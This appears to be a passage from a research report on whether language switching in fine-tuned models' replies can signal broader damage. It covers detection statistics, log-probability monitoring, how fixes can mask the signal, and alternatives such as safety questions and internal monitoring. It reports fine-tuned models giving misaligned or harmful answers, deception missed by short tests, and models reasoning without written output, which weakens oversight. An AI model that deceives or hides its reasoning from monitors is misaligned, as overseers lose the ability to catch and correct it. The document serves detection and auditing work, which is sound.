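- Short text. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) reports that an identifier was 80% accurate on what a model produced internally while translating single words. A label counted as correct if it matched any word in a mixed output. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025), a test of identifiers, covers only sentences and paragraphs and leaves single words as a separate challenge.
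- Code. Most programming languages use English words, so a correct Chinese reply with a few lines of Python looks mixed. The parser therefore has to remove code first.
- Names. *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?* (2025), a study of ten languages, found that language models often mistake proper nouns for foreign insertions.
- Loanwords. The same models often mistook real switches for borrowed words, so asking a chatbot to review the identifier's decisions won't reliably correct them.

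Small error rates add up over a long reply. If an identifier mislabels 1% of lines that are in the correct language, and its errors are independent, the chance that it mislabels at least one line in a ten-line reply is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Many of these errors cancel out when the developer compares all three models using the same identifier. They won't if the fine-tuned model writes shorter lines or uses more names, so someone should also read the flagged replies.

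A graded score can show a partial change that a yes-or-no label hides. *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025) measures language drift in corrected sentences as

drift = P(l | output) − P(l | input)

where P is the identifier's probability that a text is in language l. A developer could replace the input with the original model's reply to the same prompt. If the identifier gives the original's reply a 97% probability of being Portuguese and the fine-tuned model's reply 62%, the drift is −0.35, even though both replies would get the label "Portuguese". Names and short lines can also lower this score, so it doesn't remove the need to read the replies.

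### How many replies the check needs

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 300 independent replies and none contains a switch. If the true switching rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, that is about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%, but it could easily be 0.5%. The 95% upper limit after n replies without a switch is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies.

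Repeated answers to the same prompt aren't independent. With m replies per prompt and a correlation of r between them, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the 300 replies are ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and the correlation r between answers to the same prompt is 0.2, they carry about as much information as 107 independent replies. The upper limit on the switching rate then rises to about 2.8%, so asking 300 different questions once each is better.

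Showing that switching has increased takes more replies than ruling out a high rate. The standard approximation for the number needed from each model is

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level. An increase from 1% to 3% takes about 770 replies per model, and one from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300. At 200 tokens per reply, 2,300 replies from each of the three models come to about 1.4 million tokens.

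### A proposal to measure probabilities

Counting switches registers only the tokens that the model happens to draw. A developer could instead add up the probabilities of all the foreign-script tokens that it might have drawn:

q = sum of π(v | text so far) over all tokens v in unexpected scripts

If fine-tuning raises q at some position from 0.01% to 0.1%, the developer should expect 1,000 draws at that position to produce 0.1 switches before training and one afterward, which is too few to tell the models apart. Reading the probabilities instead would show the tenfold increase after a single pass through each model. Both models could process the same fixed text, such as the original model's replies, so that differences in wording don't affect the comparison. The developer would still need many prompts, because prompts differ, but probably fewer than for counting switches.

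This check is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it as a warning of harm. Related work suggests that probabilities are sensitive enough. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the prompt "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. With ten samples from each of two models, they could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a test based on multiple-choice questions. Changes made with LoRA were hard to detect with any method.

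Their test shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful, and a sum of foreign-script probabilities might not be much more specific. In one model that Kocher and colleagues studied, trained on false facts about cake baking and Python comments, the tokens with the largest increases included the Chinese words for "baking" and "cooking". These increases reflected the training topic rather than a tendency to answer in Chinese. All-caps fragments also rose, probably because the training documents had all-caps headings.

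Adding up probabilities would give less weight to these side effects than comparing raw scores does. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million has a much higher score but will still almost never appear. Like any count by script, this method would miss a switch from English to Spanish. Many companies also don't release the log probabilities it needs. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned them, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens.

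### What a flag would mean

Nobody knows the sensitivity or false alarm rate of a language check for broad damage, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a company fine-tunes 1,000 models and 50 of them (5%) are damaged. If the check has a sensitivity of 30%, it flags 15 of the damaged models. If its false alarm rate is 10%, it also flags 95 of the 950 undamaged ones. Only 15 of the 110 flagged models (about 14%) are damaged, and so are 35 of the 890 that pass (about 4%).

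The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| Assumption changed | Flagged models that are damaged | Unflagged models that are damaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 3.9% |
| Sensitivity of 60% | 24.0% | 2.3% |
| Sensitivity of 90% | 32.1% | 0.6% |
| False alarm rate of 5% | 24.0% | 3.7% |
| False alarm rate of 1% | 61.2% | 3.6% |
| 20% of fine-tunes damaged | 42.9% | 16.3% |

Lowering the false alarm rate is the best way to make a flag more meaningful. Halving it has the same effect as doubling the sensitivity, but the false alarm rate has much more room to improve because sensitivity can't exceed 100%. When a model passes, sensitivity matters far more than the false alarm rate. With the original figures, passing lowers the chance of damage only from 5% to 3.9%, which gives a developer little reassurance.

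The check could still help a company choose which models to test thoroughly. If it can afford to test only 110 of the 1,000, testing the flagged ones finds 15 damaged models, while picking at random finds five or six on average. This advantage disappears if switching is no more common in damaged models than in undamaged ones.

Establishing a low false alarm rate takes many harmless control fine-tunes. If a developer runs 20 controls and sets the alarm at the highest switching rate among them, about 1 in 21 new harmless fine-tunes will exceed it. Lowering that to 1 in 100 takes 99 controls. The developer could reuse the same controls to check many new fine-tunes, but only if the new fine-tunes start from the same model and use similar settings.

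### How developers can lose the sign

Some fixes stop language switching but may leave its cause in place. A filter such as the Language Confusion Gate is easier to handle than other fixes of this kind because developers can turn it off for the check.

A log of the gate's interventions might be an even better signal. The gate intervenes only when a token in a blocked script is on the shortlist, so the log would include switches that nearly happened. However, it would miss switches between Latin-script languages, which the gate treats as one group, and switches to scripts the gate never blocks, such as Arabic or Thai.

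Training against switching with SASFT or language-consistency rewards is harder to reverse because it changes the weights, so there is no unfiltered version of the model to examine. A developer who trains ten versions and keeps the one that switches least creates a milder form of the same problem. That version may be the least damaged, or its damage may just happen not to affect language.

In tests by Kaczér and colleagues, the same defense could affect odd output and harmful behavior differently. None of the defenses they tested targeted language switching.

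- On the medical data, they told the model during training that it was an evil assistant. Incoherent replies fell from 11.21% to 4.75%, but 9.75% of replies were still misaligned.
- Also on the medical data, a penalty kept the model's token probabilities close to the original's. Only 0.54% of general replies were incoherent, fewer than before any training. The model still gave harmful answers to 35.77% of medical questions.
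- On the security data, they mixed in ordinary chat examples. Misaligned replies fell from 26.25% to 1.38%, while incoherent replies rose from 19.38% to 26.05%.

A developer who relied on coherence would have worried about the third model but not the first two, even though the third had lost nearly all of its general misalignment. Language switching might mislead in the same way, especially after training that targets it directly. It is safer to fix the cause, such as mismatched training pairs, and to keep the check's prompts out of training and model selection.

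### Other ways to look for damage

A broader audit can find changes that nobody thought to count. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that gives the same prompts to a model before and after a change, using the same sampling settings. The audit groups the prompts by topic. For each group, a strong language model reads about 20 replies from each version and describes how they differ. A cheaper model then uses this description to guess which version wrote each reply in a new set. The description counts as valid only if the guesses pass a statistical test that corrects for the number of descriptions tried.

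The audit found that after the researchers edited ten facts in the weights of Llama 3 8B, the model drifted into talk of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union and often answered as if filling in an assessment form. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception, which standard yes-or-no tests had failed to show. This is a rare case of topic drift, format drift and a worrying change in values in the same model, but the evidence comes from only one edited model, with no harmless control.

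Each description cost about $0.09 to write and test, so the 200 in a full audit cost roughly $18. The researchers also had to generate 16,000 to 82,000 replies for each combination of model change and prompt set. The 1.4 million tokens in the language check would cost just over a dollar at the $0.80 per million tokens they paid for output from the cheaper model.

However, this audit would probably miss rare language switches. If a model switches in 1% of replies, a sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including one. The instructions also tell the first model to favor differences in content over style or format. Even a correct description of rare switching would fail the statistical test. Pope and colleagues measure success by the chance that a reply from one version scores higher than a reply from the other, so guessing gives 50%. The weakest differences that passed scored about 57%. If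 switching were the only difference between the versions, it would have to occur in about 14% of replies to reach that score. The language check would therefore be a useful addition to the audit if rare switches do indicate damage.

The strongest alternative to the language check is asking the model direct safety questions. Kaczér and colleagues used only 24, made from eight questions in three formats. If a model gives misaligned answers about 20% of the time, as theirs did after harmful medical training, 14 independent replies have a 95% chance of including at least one misaligned answer. Checking 14 replies takes far less work than comparing the language of thousands.

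Subtler damage is harder to find this way. At the 4.01% rate that followed fine-tuning on insecure code, it takes 74 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. The model trained on harmless code would also have about a 63% chance of giving at least one in 74 replies. The EMERGE results showed that short tests can also miss deception altogether. A language check might help in these cases, but nobody has shown that it does.

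A third option is to monitor the model's internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic is putting more work into this because, as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, people may catch fewer problems by reading their answers and reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A language check has the same weakness as reading answers and reasoning, because it depends entirely on written output.

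Examining a model's internals can also show what fine-tuning changed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual neurons in a fine-tuned model with those in the original, which doesn't require training a separate tool. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models, and the models tested included some with emergent misalignment. The tool that helped explain Claude Opus 4.6's language switching takes more preparation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that automated auditors with this tool beat those using other methods on a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

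Both methods require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial fine-tuning service usually don't have. Internal monitors also need harmless controls, as Kaplan's experiments showed, and the trait-space monitor rarely gave early warning. A customer who can see only the model's replies can still run a language check or ask direct safety questions.

### What to do after a positive result

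The developer should first repeat the prompts that produced switches, read the replies and rule out a software fault. They should then inspect the training data, starting with any mismatched pairs like those behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies. They should also check whether any reward ignores language or favors a particular one.

If the training data are unavailable or too large to read, comparing token scores may help. Kocher and colleagues recommend their method as one of the first steps in an audit. With about 1,000 samples of ordinary text, it can suggest which topics or habits the training strengthened.

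If the training data explain the switching, the developer should correct the data and train again. The switching is then no longer evidence of wider damage, so with the invented figures above, the chance of damage returns to about 5%. The model could still be damaged, so it is still worth asking it a small set of direct safety questions.

If the data don't explain the switching, the model should get priority for the more resource-intensive tests. These should cover refusals, deception and general capability, and should also be run on the harmless control. Some questions should be in the language the model switched into and some in the format of its training data, since a fine-tuned model may misbehave more in that format.
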